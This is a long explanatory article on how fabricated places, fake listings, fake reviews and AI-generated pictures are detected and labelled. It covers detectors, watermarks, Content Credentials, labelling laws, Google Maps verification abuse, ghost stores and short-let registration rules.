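JPEG compression, as well as the new generators, may have caused the older detectors to fail. The researchers saved every picture again as a JPEG, which discards fine detail that people are unlikely to miss. Many of the traces of AI generation are in that detail. Social networks also compress pictures and often resize them. A screenshot records only what the screen displays, at the screen's resolution, so it changes the relationships between pixels even if the picture looks the same. Cropping, sharpening or adding a filter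 can have a similar effect. According to Kellogg Insight, the researcher Groh notes that models often fail to identify fakes after subtle changes like these.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) measures how much such changes matter. One detector, DNF, caught 90.6% of generated pictures at first but only 0.05% in one test of real-world conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, fell from 85% to 62%. Another detector, GramNet, caught about 80% in every condition, but the share of real pictures it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 38%. How much these changes weaken a detector therefore depends heavily on which traces it uses.

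Liang and colleagues did the same for video. They converted clips to another format, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a fake news badge. Five versions of detectors built on multimodal models caught an average of 46% of the original fakes and 1.4% after all four changes. The full treatment is harsher than ordinary sharing, because most online videos run at more than eight frames a second. But converting the format alone cut the rate to 30%, and adding the badge to the converted clips cut it to 14%. The badge made the detectors more likely to miss fakes, much as the presence of a reporter led the wife at Kuak to trust the cable car video.

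Text detectors work better on new models than on new kinds of writing. Schäfer and colleagues trained a detector on their Google reviews and measured its F1 score, which falls when the detector misses fakes or raises false alarms. It scored 99.98% on other reviews from the same collection and above 99% on reviews by three models it had not seen, but between 30% and 41% on Reddit posts, news articles and film reviews. Similarly, in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one detector trained on ChatGPT's answers worked almost as well on five other models, while another performed close to chance on a different set of questions. A travel site that wants to screen reviews should therefore test a detector on its own reviews, including short ones, before trusting a developer's figures.

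### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest listings than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose a website has 100,000 rental listings and 1.5% of them are fake, which is close to the estimate for Craigslist in 2014. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and flags 5% of the honest listings would flag 1,350 fake listings and 4,925 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
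|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake** | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| **Honest** | 4,925 | 93,575 | 98,500 |
| **Total** | 6,275 | 93,725 | 100,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 6,275 flags, or about 22%, are right, because the 5% of honest listings that are wrongly flagged far outnumber all the fakes. In general, the share of flags that are right is *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of listings that are fake (the base rate), *t* is the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest listings it wrongly flags.

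Catching more fakes barely raises the share of flags that are right. If a detector caught every fake but also flagged 5% of honest listings, 23% of its flags would be right. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% would raise that share to 73%, even if the detector caught only 90% of fakes. Microsoft's team says its picture detector is right more than 95% of the time on both real and generated pictures, so a 5% false alarm rate is realistic for a good detector under good conditions. Ding and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 10% of real pictures, and with its error rates only about 11% of flags would be right.

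If the website removed every flagged listing automatically, the share of fakes among the remaining listings would fall from 1.5% to 0.16%. But it would also take down nearly four honest listings for every fake, and the landlords who posted them would lose tenants or move to a competing site. Removal could hurt a landlord who has only one flat and one account more than a fraudster, who can post another advert in minutes.

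The same flags are more useful for choosing which listings people should check. At five minutes each, checking the 6,275 flagged listings would take about 520 hours, compared with more than 8,300 for every listing on the site. About one in five of the flagged listings would be fake, compared with one in 67 across the site. Reviewers need more evidence than the pictures, though, or they may do little better than the players in Microsoft's quiz. The site could hide a flagged listing until the advertiser proves they have the right to let the home. An honest landlord flagged by mistake would then face some paperwork and a short delay.

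A second test can also reduce false alarms. If the site ran another test with the same error rates on the 6,275 flagged listings, it would flag 1,215 fakes and about 246 honest ones, so about 83% of the final flags would be right. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two picture detectors would probably both wrongly flag the same oddly lit kitchen, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

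### Detection by behaviour

Account activity is one kind of evidence. Platforms can see when someone opened an account, which devices and internet addresses it uses, how often it posts and sometimes where its money goes.

Account age is the simplest clue, because fraudsters need new accounts when they lose old ones, but it is weak by itself. Ott and colleagues excluded reviews by first-time reviewers from their honest sample because they thought these were more likely to be fake. This removed 1,607 of 3,731 otherwise suitable reviews, or 43%. A site that did the same would lose many honest reviews.

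A sudden burst of reviews is another clue. If a café that normally gets two reviews a week gets 20 in a day, someone may have bought them, though a popular video or a local festival could also cause a burst. Shared payment details are stronger evidence, because 20 landlords with different names and writing styles are unlikely to have the same bank account unless they use the same letting agent.

Software can also look for links between reviewers by building a network that connects each account to the businesses it has reviewed. Suppose two people each review five of a city's 10,000 restaurants. If they chose at random, the chance that exactly three of their choices matched would be less than one in a billion. In practice, many diners visit the same famous places, so three shared reviews of obscure restaurants should be much stronger evidence of a link than three of popular ones. When dozens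 of accounts praise the same obscure businesses, their reviews probably come from the same seller.

Better text and pictures do little to hide any of this. A model can write 100 reviews in 100 different styles, but the seller still needs accounts to post them from, and those cost the same whether a person or a model writes the reviews. The seller can avoid a burst by spreading the reviews over several months, but then the customer waits longer for a better rating. More fluent English would not have hidden the bursts of automated replies from the credit-report scammers on Craigslist either.

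*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, uses software to check hundreds of data points for signs such as unusual activity or coordination. The software finds about 82% of the fake reviews that the site removes, but that figure doesn't show how many fake reviews the software misses.

Lerman and colleagues also used timing to look for AI-written reviews without judging the text. They analysed more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 around the dates when OpenAI released new models or cut prices. In the week after a release or price cut, reviews without proof of a purchase or other experience became slightly more negative than verified ones. New models accounted for most of the effect, and short bursts of reviews followed their release.

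The researchers interpret this as businesses using the new models to attack competitors, which would fit Meng's finding that people are worse at spotting fake complaints. But customers with genuine complaints could also have used the new models to write them, and Trustpilot may have been better at removing fake praise. The study is stronger evidence that new models change reviewing behaviour than that the extra reviews were fraudulent.

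Account behaviour is also a poor guide to whether some places are fabricated. An established travel account that shares a fake Christmas market otherwise behaves as usual, and thousands of people sharing a real event can look coordinated. A fraudster who clones one listing from a hijacked account leaves few links to trace. AI agents that can use websites could imitate months of ordinary activity more cheaply than people can, although they would still need separate accounts and somewhere to receive the money.

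### Generated pictures in honest adverts

The base-rate example assumed a detector of fake listings, but most of the software described here detects generated text or pictures. The difference matters most for homes, because honest landlords and agents often use altered pictures, while fraudsters who clone listings use the landlord's real pictures.

Suppose that 10% of the 98,500 honest listings and 20% of the 1,500 fakes contain generated or altered pictures. The 10% is roughly the share that Coraly found among listing photographs, but the 20% is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it. A perfect picture detector would flag 300 fakes and 9,850 honest listings, so only about 3% of the flagged listings would be fake. It would also miss the other 1,200 fakes, because their photographs are real.

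## Content Credentials, watermarks and labelling laws

AI-generated pictures are much easier to detect when they are deliberately marked, and several large AI companies now add two kinds of mark. *Content Credentials* are signed provenance data attached to the file, in an open format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. A *watermark* is a signal in the content itself, either visible, like the Veo logo on the cable car video, or hidden.

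Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a Christmas market in front of a castle and posts a screenshot of it on Instagram. The original file has both Content Credentials and a hidden watermark. The credentials are gone by the time anyone sees the post. The watermark may still be there, but viewers could easily see no label.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials involve four steps, the last of which takes place on the viewer's side:

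1. The generator writes a record of the picture's origin, including the name of the software and the fact that an AI model created the picture. If the user later edits the picture in a program that supports the format, the program adds its own record and keeps the earlier one.
2. The generator calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and puts it in the record. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so the record fits only this file.
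3. The company signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority confirms that the public key belongs to the company.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If everything matches, it can display the record.

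Changing "AI model" to "camera" in a Content Credentials record breaks its signature, and if the record is moved to another picture, its hash no longer matches. But anyone can delete the record, which leaves a picture that looks like the many authentic ones that never had credentials. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) calls the data "tamperproof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate.

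In the Christmas market example, the screenshot has no credentials because the phone makes a new file from what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that resizing a picture, changing its format, or uploading and downloading it can also remove or break them. People can lose them without meaning to. A reporter for The Decoder right-clicked on a Sora video, chose "Save as", and got a copy with no credentials.

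Content Credentials can mislead even when they stay attached to an image. If someone prints the AI-generated image of the market and photographs the print with a camera that signs its pictures, the new photo will have a valid record showing that a camera took it.

### How a hidden watermark survives a screenshot

Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small changes to the picture itself, so a screenshot copies them too. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July.

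A change to a picture can be invisible to people but easy for software to detect. In a simplified example, a company randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each of a picture's million pixels, keeps the pattern secret, and changes each pixel's brightness by that amount on a scale from 0 to 255. To look for the pattern later, its software subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the results.

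In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results nearly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 across a million pixels, the average is typically about 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05 away from zero. In a marked picture, the average is about 1, or 20 times as large. If compression destroyed 80% of the pattern, the average would still be about 0.2, four times the typical distance from zero in an unmarked picture. The signal is also detectable after most of the picture is cropped away, provided the software can line the pattern up again. Modern systems use neural networks to add and read the signal, but they also spread it across many pixels.

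Annie Lab found a SynthID watermark in a screen capture of a viral Veo video, in which a reporter watches a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. The fact-checkers had early access to Google's SynthID Detector. Google's image search, which anyone could use, was less reliable and missed the video in some attempts, though Annie Lab did not report how often. The video's likely creator had mentioned AI and Veo 3 in the original TikTok caption, but people who saw a copy on Threads or Facebook may not have seen it.

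A watermark can confirm that someone used an AI tool, but it gives much less detail than a signed record. In November 2026, a picture of a Christmas market behind metal bars spread on X as evidence of how threatening such markets had become. One post paired it with an Austrian flag and another with a German one. Wannenmacher (2026) examined the file in *Weihnachtsmarkt hinter Gittern* for the fact-checking site Mimikama. An ordinary detector rated it 76.6% likely to be AI-generated, which left considerable doubt. OpenAI's public checker then found a SynthID watermark in it, and another in a version with barbed wire and security equipment.

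This proved that someone had used OpenAI's tools on both pictures, but it did not show which parts they had changed or whether they had started from a photograph of a real market.

### Watermarks in text

OpenAI began extending its provenance marks to text in the EU in October 2026. Text is harder to mark than pictures because it has no pixels to adjust. One common method changes how the model chooses between likely words. At each step, a secret rule divides those words into two groups, and the model picks from the favoured group more often than it would by chance.

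Suppose half of all words would fall in the favoured group by chance, but a watermarked model chooses from it 70% of the time. A 30-word review from that model would contain about 21 favoured words instead of 15. About one unmarked review in 50 would reach 21 by chance, which is too many false alarms for a site that checks millions of reviews. A 600-word article would contain about 420 favoured words instead of 300, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. This kind of watermark would therefore suit articles like the one about Weldborough's hot springs better than short reviews, although paraphrasing the article could still remove it.

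### Why a missing mark doesn't clear a picture

OpenAI's checker looks only for marks from OpenAI's own tools, and OpenAI warns developers that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out another company's model. The picture may also predate the watermark, or editing may have left the signal too weak to read.

A missing mark is stronger evidence that a picture wasn't generated when more generated pictures have marks. Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are generated, and a checker finds marks in 60% of the generated pictures and in none of the others. It identifies 300 generated pictures, but 200 of the 700 unmarked ones (29%) are also generated. If the checker finds marks in only 20% of the generated pictures, 44% of the unmarked ones are generated, only slightly below the 50% before checking.

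Checking a picture for several companies' marks is slow. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers have to upload the picture to each company's system separately. Asking a chatbot instead is unreliable. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a video with Content Credentials, ChatGPT said the video had none.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most viewers will never upload a holiday picture to a checker, so Content Credentials and watermarks help them only if the platform reads them and displays a label.

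In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

A platform that removes the credentials can still label the content if it reads them during the upload and adds its own label before discarding them. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

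In a larger test that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new pictures and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105, or 14%. The results also depended on which tool made the file and which device uploaded it. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai.

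IPTC (2026) highlights a more encouraging result from the same audit, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Five months earlier, two of the three had shown no label on The Washington Post's Sora video. This is good evidence that labelling can work when the generator adds a standard mark and the platform checks for it.

Both audits used mainstream tools and platforms that had promised to label AI content, so content from someone trying to avoid a label would probably be labelled less often. Instagram's result is the most relevant here because Vathoulla saw the nonexistent market at Buckingham Palace on Instagram.

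### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels affect people who notice them. Drawing on research with Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that labelling effectively informed people that content was fake.

Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. If pictures work the same way, a label would keep some visitors away from a real village fair that used a generated poster, while many people would still believe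 a labelled picture of a market that doesn't exist.

A viewer can also accept the label and still think the event is real. Organisers often advertise before there is anything to photograph, so a "made with AI" label under a picture of a market could just mean that the organiser wanted an illustration, as in Redruth.

Incomplete labelling may also lead people to trust whatever has no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with false news headlines. With no warnings, participants would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines had a "false" warning, participants would consider sharing 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without a warning.

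With those figures, warnings reduce overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 30% of those headlines. At Instagram's 14%, people would share about 33% of the false headlines, slightly more than with no warnings. But this calculation probably overstates the danger for AI labels, which are weaker than "false" warnings. People who rarely see labels may also not treat a missing label as a sign that content is genuine. The risk is likely to grow if labels become common enough for people to rely on them but still miss many fakes.

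### Who has to mark and who has to label

Lawmakers in the EU, California and China have all made AI companies mark what their generators produce. Their rules differ more on who has to tell viewers that content is AI-generated. The last column shows how each set of rules would apply to the Kuak Skyride video, which appeared before any of them took effect.

| Rules | Who must mark | Who must inform viewers | Would they cover the Skyride's maker? |
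|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide generators | People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Only if making the video was a professional activity |
| California AI Transparency Act | Companies whose generators have over a million monthly users | Platforms with over two million monthly users, from January 2027 | No |
| China's labelling measures | Companies that provide generators | Those companies, platforms and the people who post | Only on services in China |

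### Article 50 in the EU

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of generators that were already on the market. Professional users got no extra time to label deepfakes, but they don't have to label anything generated before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

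A voluntary code of practice gives companies an accepted way to comply with Article 50. According to IPTC, companies that sign its first section must add signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and provide a free way to detect them. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detection tools work together, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each one. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed this section, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or ByteDance. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 if they offer a generator in the EU.

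The Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". A literal reading could exclude a cable car that never existed. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) avoid this by including anything that could plausibly exist, which would cover the Skyride and the palace market. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the definition more narrowly.

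The exemption for personal use is a bigger gap. The guidelines exempt people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media, but not those who regularly earn money from doing so. An established creator paid for views would have to label a fake attraction, while a hobbyist would not. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a new account that has not yet qualified for a platform's payments. Living outside the EU does not exempt someone who posts a deepfake on the open internet, but a regulator would still have to find them.

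Accounts that only share someone else's picture don't have to label it under Article 50. london.travelers would have to label a picture like its palace one today only if it had made the picture itself. Platforms don't have to label pictures they only share either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent labels as one possible measure.

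The rules for text are narrower still. Professional users must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines exclude most advertising copy, so a tour company's list of hot springs would probably not need a label. They also exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

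Article 50 already applied in Romania when the coaches arrived in Jurilovca for the festival in September 2026. Article 50's main protection for chatbot users is that they must know they are talking to an AI system. The tourists who asked ChatGPT about the festival already knew this, so that protection did not warn them that the answer was wrong.

### California and China

California law has required large AI providers to mark the pictures, video and audio their systems generate since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), they must embed a hidden disclosure, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. The hidden disclosure identifies the system and when it made the content. People who use these systems don't have to label what they post.

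From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and to make it clear to users when reliable data shows that a generator made or substantially altered the content. Instagram often missed this step in Indicator's audits. The requirement would help with reposted pictures, since it applies no matter who uploads them, but only if the credentials survived until the upload. A screenshot would defeat it unless the platform also checked for watermarks.

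Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed. Only public authorities can sue, so a tourist who bought a train ticket because of an unlabelled picture could not use this law to recover the fare. In August 2026, state legislators were considering a rewrite of the law, Senate Bill 1000, which would remove the one-million-user threshold for providers.

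China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible one to content that could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for these labels and warn viewers that content is AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, possibly generated if only the uploader declares it, and suspected of being generated if there is neither but the platform detects signs of AI.

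China's rules require people who post generated content to declare it, and forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging a label. A hobbyist who posted a fake cable car on a Chinese platform without declaring it would be breaking these rules. But providers can supply files without a visible label to users who ask for them and accept responsibility for labelling. The "suspected" level also depends on detectors, which can raise false alarms. The rules would not have helped the viewers in Malaysia, who saw the Skyride on Facebook and TikTok.

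### Whether fabricators can avoid the marks

Supporters of these rules argue that they can work even though people who invent places won't label their content. They say most of the fake content comes from mainstream tools, which can mark their output by default before the user receives the file. The fabricator would then have to remove the mark, and some won't know it's there or won't bother.

A few cases support this reply. The Skyride video had a Veo logo, and the pothole video and the two Christmas market pictures that Wannenmacher checked had SynthID watermarks. More companies are using the same system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency tools such as SynthID. If platforms checked for one widely used watermark, they could label every copy of a fake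 market picture that still had it, including screenshots.

But the known cases are a biased sample. A fact-checker can confirm a watermark only if the generator added one and nobody removed it, so lures made with other tools are less likely to be included. Nobody seems to have measured what share of fabricated places come from generators that mark their output.

Mainstream tools have also left some content unmarked. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post, and online services were offering to remove the visible watermark. People who run an open model on their own computer can often switch off its watermark. Starting in January 2027, California will ban websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that don't add the required marks, according to Mayer Brown (2025),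 but people will still have the copies they downloaded earlier.

How much effort a fabricator puts into removing a mark depends on the motive. A careless marketer has no reason to remove one, and someone who posts dozens of videos for views may not think it worth the effort. Someone hoping to collect a $1,000 rental deposit has more reason to, unless the pictures are real ones copied from a landlord. Someone inventing a Christmas market can avoid the marks altogether by using a real picture of a market in another city.

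## Checking that a business or a home exists

Checking whether a Christmas market exists could expose an invented one even if every picture of it came from a real market. Google has long experience with such checks, because anyone can ask it to add a business to Google Maps and a false entry can be worth money. For example, someone locked out at night may phone the nearest locksmith on the map without seeing the shop, so a listing can bring in calls even if the shop doesn't exist.

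In *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (2017), Huang, Grundman and colleagues studied more than 100,000 business profiles that Google had suspended for abuse. The profiles had appeared on the map between June 2014 and September 2015. Some of the researchers worked for Google, which supplied the data and kept the exact totals confidential.

### Postcards to a rented mailbox

To verify a new profile, Google mailed a postcard with a PIN to the business's address, and the owner entered the PIN on a website. If the business was already on the map and Google trusted the source of its phone number, Google could deliver the PIN by automated call instead. About 80% of the abusive profiles that passed one of these checks used the postcard.

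The postcard proved only that someone could collect mail at an address. Many fraudsters rented mailboxes at UPS stores and used each one for dozens of businesses. In the United States, a quarter of the abusive profiles verified by mail shared their address with at least nine others, compared with 1% of active profiles. Some fraudsters advertised "stay at home jobs" on Craigslist and had applicants receive the postcards for them.

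A fraudster could also use a mailbox in one state to verify a business in another:

1. The fraudster entered the mailbox's address with a deliberate mistake, such as "l23 Park St" with a letter L in place of the 1.
2. The postal service could still read the address and delivered the card, but Google's software could not, so it asked the fraudster to mark the location on the map.
3. The fraudster marked a spot in another state, then changed the written address to match it.

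One locksmith supposedly in Yadkinville, North Carolina, had passed the check at a UPS store in White Plains, New York. Two-thirds of the abusive US profiles changed ZIP code after registration, compared with 9% of active ones.

For restaurants and hotels, the fraudster instead claimed a real business's profile, waited for the postcard to arrive there, then phoned and persuaded an employee to read out the PIN.

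### Selling the phone calls

Locksmiths made up 26% of the abusive profiles worldwide and 44% of those in the United States. Plumbers, electricians and other contractors made up another 15% worldwide. These tradespeople travel to the customer, so the customer has no reason to visit the address.

The profiles listed what looked like local numbers, but 91% of the abusive locksmith profiles in the United States used cheap internet phone numbers. Huang and colleagues report, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that calls went to a call centre, which passed customers to real local tradespeople for a referral fee. Some locksmiths demanded far more than the price quoted on the phone. The hijacked restaurant and hotel profiles sent customers to a booking site that took a commission. Those customers usually got the meal or room they wanted, and the business bore the cost.

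Google stopped 85% of abusive registrations before they appeared on Google Maps. The profiles that did appear lasted a median of 8.6 days before Google suspended them. They received about 0.5% of all views of US businesses, but 11% of the views of locksmiths. In West Harrison, New York, 83% of the locksmith listings in search results were abusive.

Grundman and Thomas (2017), in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, summarised the study's finding as fewer than 0.5% of local searches leading to fake listings. That is too reassuring, because the study covered only the profiles that Google had caught, and it counted views rather than searches. If each search shows three businesses, 0.5% of views could affect up to 1.5% of searches.

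The researchers said they couldn't estimate how many fakes Google had missed, because Street View pictures may be out of date and don't show who rents a particular suite. Someone might also have to hire a locksmith to find out whether the business is dishonest.

### Google's checks since the study

Google has since blocked the easiest methods. According to UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, it banned bulk registration at most addresses and required further verification for implausibly long moves. Limiting registrations raises the fraudster's costs even if the postcard proves no more than before. For example, if a mailbox costs $20 (an invented figure), verification costs 40 cents per profile when the mailbox serves 50 profiles and $20 when it serves only one.

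Google removed more than 13 million fake business profiles in 2025, compared with more than 12 million removed or blocked in 2024. It is hard to tell whether the problem is growing, because reports of earlier figures conflict. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* gives 20 million for 2022 and 12 million for 2023, while Google told CBS News that the 2023 figure was about a million higher than the year before. The two figures for 2022 may count different things, such as attempts to create a profile and profiles that Google took down.

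CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps* describes a lawsuit by Google that began when a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it. Google then found and removed more than 10,000 listings, some invented and some hijacked. Many were for locksmiths and towing companies, as in the 2017 study. Google accused a man of creating and selling false profiles as part of a wider network.

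Google now asks many new businesses for a video, filmed by the owner in a single take, that shows the surroundings, the business's sign or equipment, and something only a manager could do, such as unlocking the door. This is better evidence than a postcard, which someone could receive at a rented mailbox without having any premises to film. But in a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused a man in California of using props to pass video checks for businesses that did not exist.

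Generated video could make the props unnecessary. A fraudster could give a generator a photograph of a real street and ask for a clip of someone unlocking a shop there. Google's reviewers might not notice, since people in Xue and colleagues' test did only slightly better than chance at spotting generated clips. If the app accepts only live video from the phone's camera, the fraudster would also need a way to get the clip into the app, such as software that imitates a camera.

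There seems to be no documented case of a generated video passing Google's check, though the public would probably hear of one only if Google later caught it and disclosed it. Generated video would be most useful to fraudsters abroad, who can't easily film a street in Texas. A live call would be harder to fake, because the reviewer could ask the owner to turn around and read the sign across the road. An honest locksmith who works from a van may have little to film except the van and some tools, so video checks are weakest for locksmiths, the trade that fraudsters imitated most.

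### Boutiques with no shop

In July 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) warned about four clothing and shoe websites, including Everly Melbourne and Willow & Grace Adelaide. In *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses*, the ACCC alleges that their operators were overseas, were not closing down and supplied poor-quality goods. The ACCC had received at least 360 reports about 60 such retailers since the start of the year.

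A typical ghost store has a place in its name, a touching story about its owners and a closing-down sale that "ends tonight". Some stores show AI-generated portraits of the supposed owners, and a picture's web address can reveal that it came from an AI tool. The Guardian reported that one store, Maison Canberra, had no shopfront in Australia and used a false closing-down story to attract buyers.

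Most of the complaints concern shops that send something. Consumer NZ's *How to get your money back from 'ghost stores'* (2026) describes how Anna spent NZ$124 on two "premium cotton" dresses from Elyse Auckland. One was like "a children's tent" and plainly not cotton. The shop eventually agreed to a refund if she returned them to China. She paid $66 for postage, but the recipient refused the parcel and it came back to her. Even with a full refund, she would have recovered only $58 after postage.

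Other ghost stores send nothing, which is advance-payment fraud, but neither the ACCC nor Consumer NZ gives a separate count of these. Sending a cheap dress probably helps the operator stay in business longer, because the bank then has to settle a dispute about quality rather than about a missing parcel. In both cases, Consumer NZ recommends a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the card payment.

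An existence check also works for both kinds of shop, since neither has the premises it describes. The ACCC tells shoppers to look up the business name in the Australian Business Register, and Consumer NZ suggests the Companies Register and Google Maps. A missing entry is strong evidence against a company that claims to have run a Melbourne boutique for decades, but weaker evidence against someone who sews at home in New Zealand, where sole traders don't have to register as companies.

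A matching entry doesn't prove that a store is real either. Some ghost stores use names close to those of real boutiques, and a fraudster could copy a real company's registration number. To check, the shopper would need to contact the registered company using details from a source other than the website. A match on Google Maps is only as reliable as Google's verification.

Ghost stores often close and reopen under another name, so platforms can track them more easily than shoppers can. The ACCC wrote to Meta, which carries many of the stores' adverts, and to Shopify, whose software runs many of the stores. Either company could ask a store for its registration number and send a code to the contact details on the register.

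*GECKO* (2025) proposes that a building's owner or a city issue signed certificates listing the shops and payment services that really operate there. A customer's phone could then detect a fraudulent QR code stuck over the real one on a parking meter. The certificates might also expose an invented boutique, but only once many building owners and cities issued them.

### Registration numbers for holiday homes

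The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1028* (2024) has applied to short-term lets since 20 May 2026. It sets common rules for registering homes but doesn't require countries to have a register, as Osborne Clarke's *Spain's Supreme Court annuls national short-let register* (2026) explains.

Where registration applies, the host declares their identity, the exact address, the type of home and the number of guests it can hold. The national, regional or local authority must then issue a number automatically and immediately. It may verify the declaration afterwards, and if the host doesn't correct a mistake, it can suspend the number and order platforms to remove the listing. Until an official has checked the declaration, the number proves only that someone submitted it.

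Platforms must ask hosts whether their area requires registration. If a host says yes, the platform must get the registration number before publishing the listing and show the number to guests. After publication, it must make "reasonable efforts" to check numbers at random. It does not have to confirm that a number is accurate before anyone can book, so an invented one could stay online until the platform catches it in a random check.

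A stolen number would pass even that check, because it is valid. Hosts must show their numbers in their listings, so someone who cloned a listing on another platform could copy the number along with the photographs. Large platforms send each home's number, address and web link to the authorities every month, so a number attached to the wrong address might stand out. But a clone with the right address would look like a host advertising on two sites, which is legal.

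A guest can use the public register to confirm that a home has a number, but may not learn whether the person asking for payment is its host. The regulation requires the register to include the numbers but not the hosts' names, and the numbers themselves can't contain personal data. An authority could solve this problem and still protect hosts' privacy by letting platforms submit a name and a number and receive only a yes or no. No case of fraud with a stolen number seems to have been documented so far.

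The rules also don't cover hotels, ordinary long-term lets, or websites that merely put hosts and guests in touch. The last exclusion applies to a typical classified advert or a post in a Facebook group, where many of the rental scams reported to the FTC began.

Registration rules can get many listings removed without showing how many are fabricated, as they have in Spain. The country's consumer ministry had Airbnb remove about 65,000 listings because they lacked a licence number, had a false or incorrect one, or didn't state whether the host was a business (Ministerio de Consumo, 2025). El Cronista's *Adiós Airbnb el Gobierno identificó 15200 anuncios de pisos turísticos ilegales* reports a related fine of €64 million. *Consumo pide a dos plataformas que retire 8.318 anuncios de pisos turísticos* (Morales Puisegur, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry asked two platforms to remove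 8,318 listings for tourist flats, which their owners had advertised as seasonal lets while accepting stays of under 31 days. Most of the homes in both groups presumably existed.

For a time, Spain also checked that a host had the right to let a property before issuing a registration number. Dirección General de Seguridad Jurídica y Fe Pública's *Resolución de 19 de enero de 2026* (2026) concerns a property registrar in Barcelona who withheld a number because the building's rules banned tourist use from the fourth floor to the nineteenth. Such a check could stop someone who has the key to a real home but no permission to let it. But it fits poorly with EU rules that call for numbers to be issued automatically, and Spain's Supreme Court annulled the national register on 19 May 2026, the day before those rules applied. El Derecho's *El Supremo tumba el Registro Único de Arrendamientos Turísticos*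 (2026) explains that the court considered registration a matter for the regions, whose own registers remain.

### Airbnb's photographs and videos

Airbnb's *How listing locations are verified* describes two ways of checking the home itself. The host can take new photographs inside and outside the home through the app while sharing a precise location, and the indoor photograph must match one in the listing. Alternatively, the host can film short videos just inside the front door, outside the home and at a nearby street sign. A listing that passes gets a "Verified Location" badge, but Airbnb can also award the badge on other evidence, including earlier guests' reviews.

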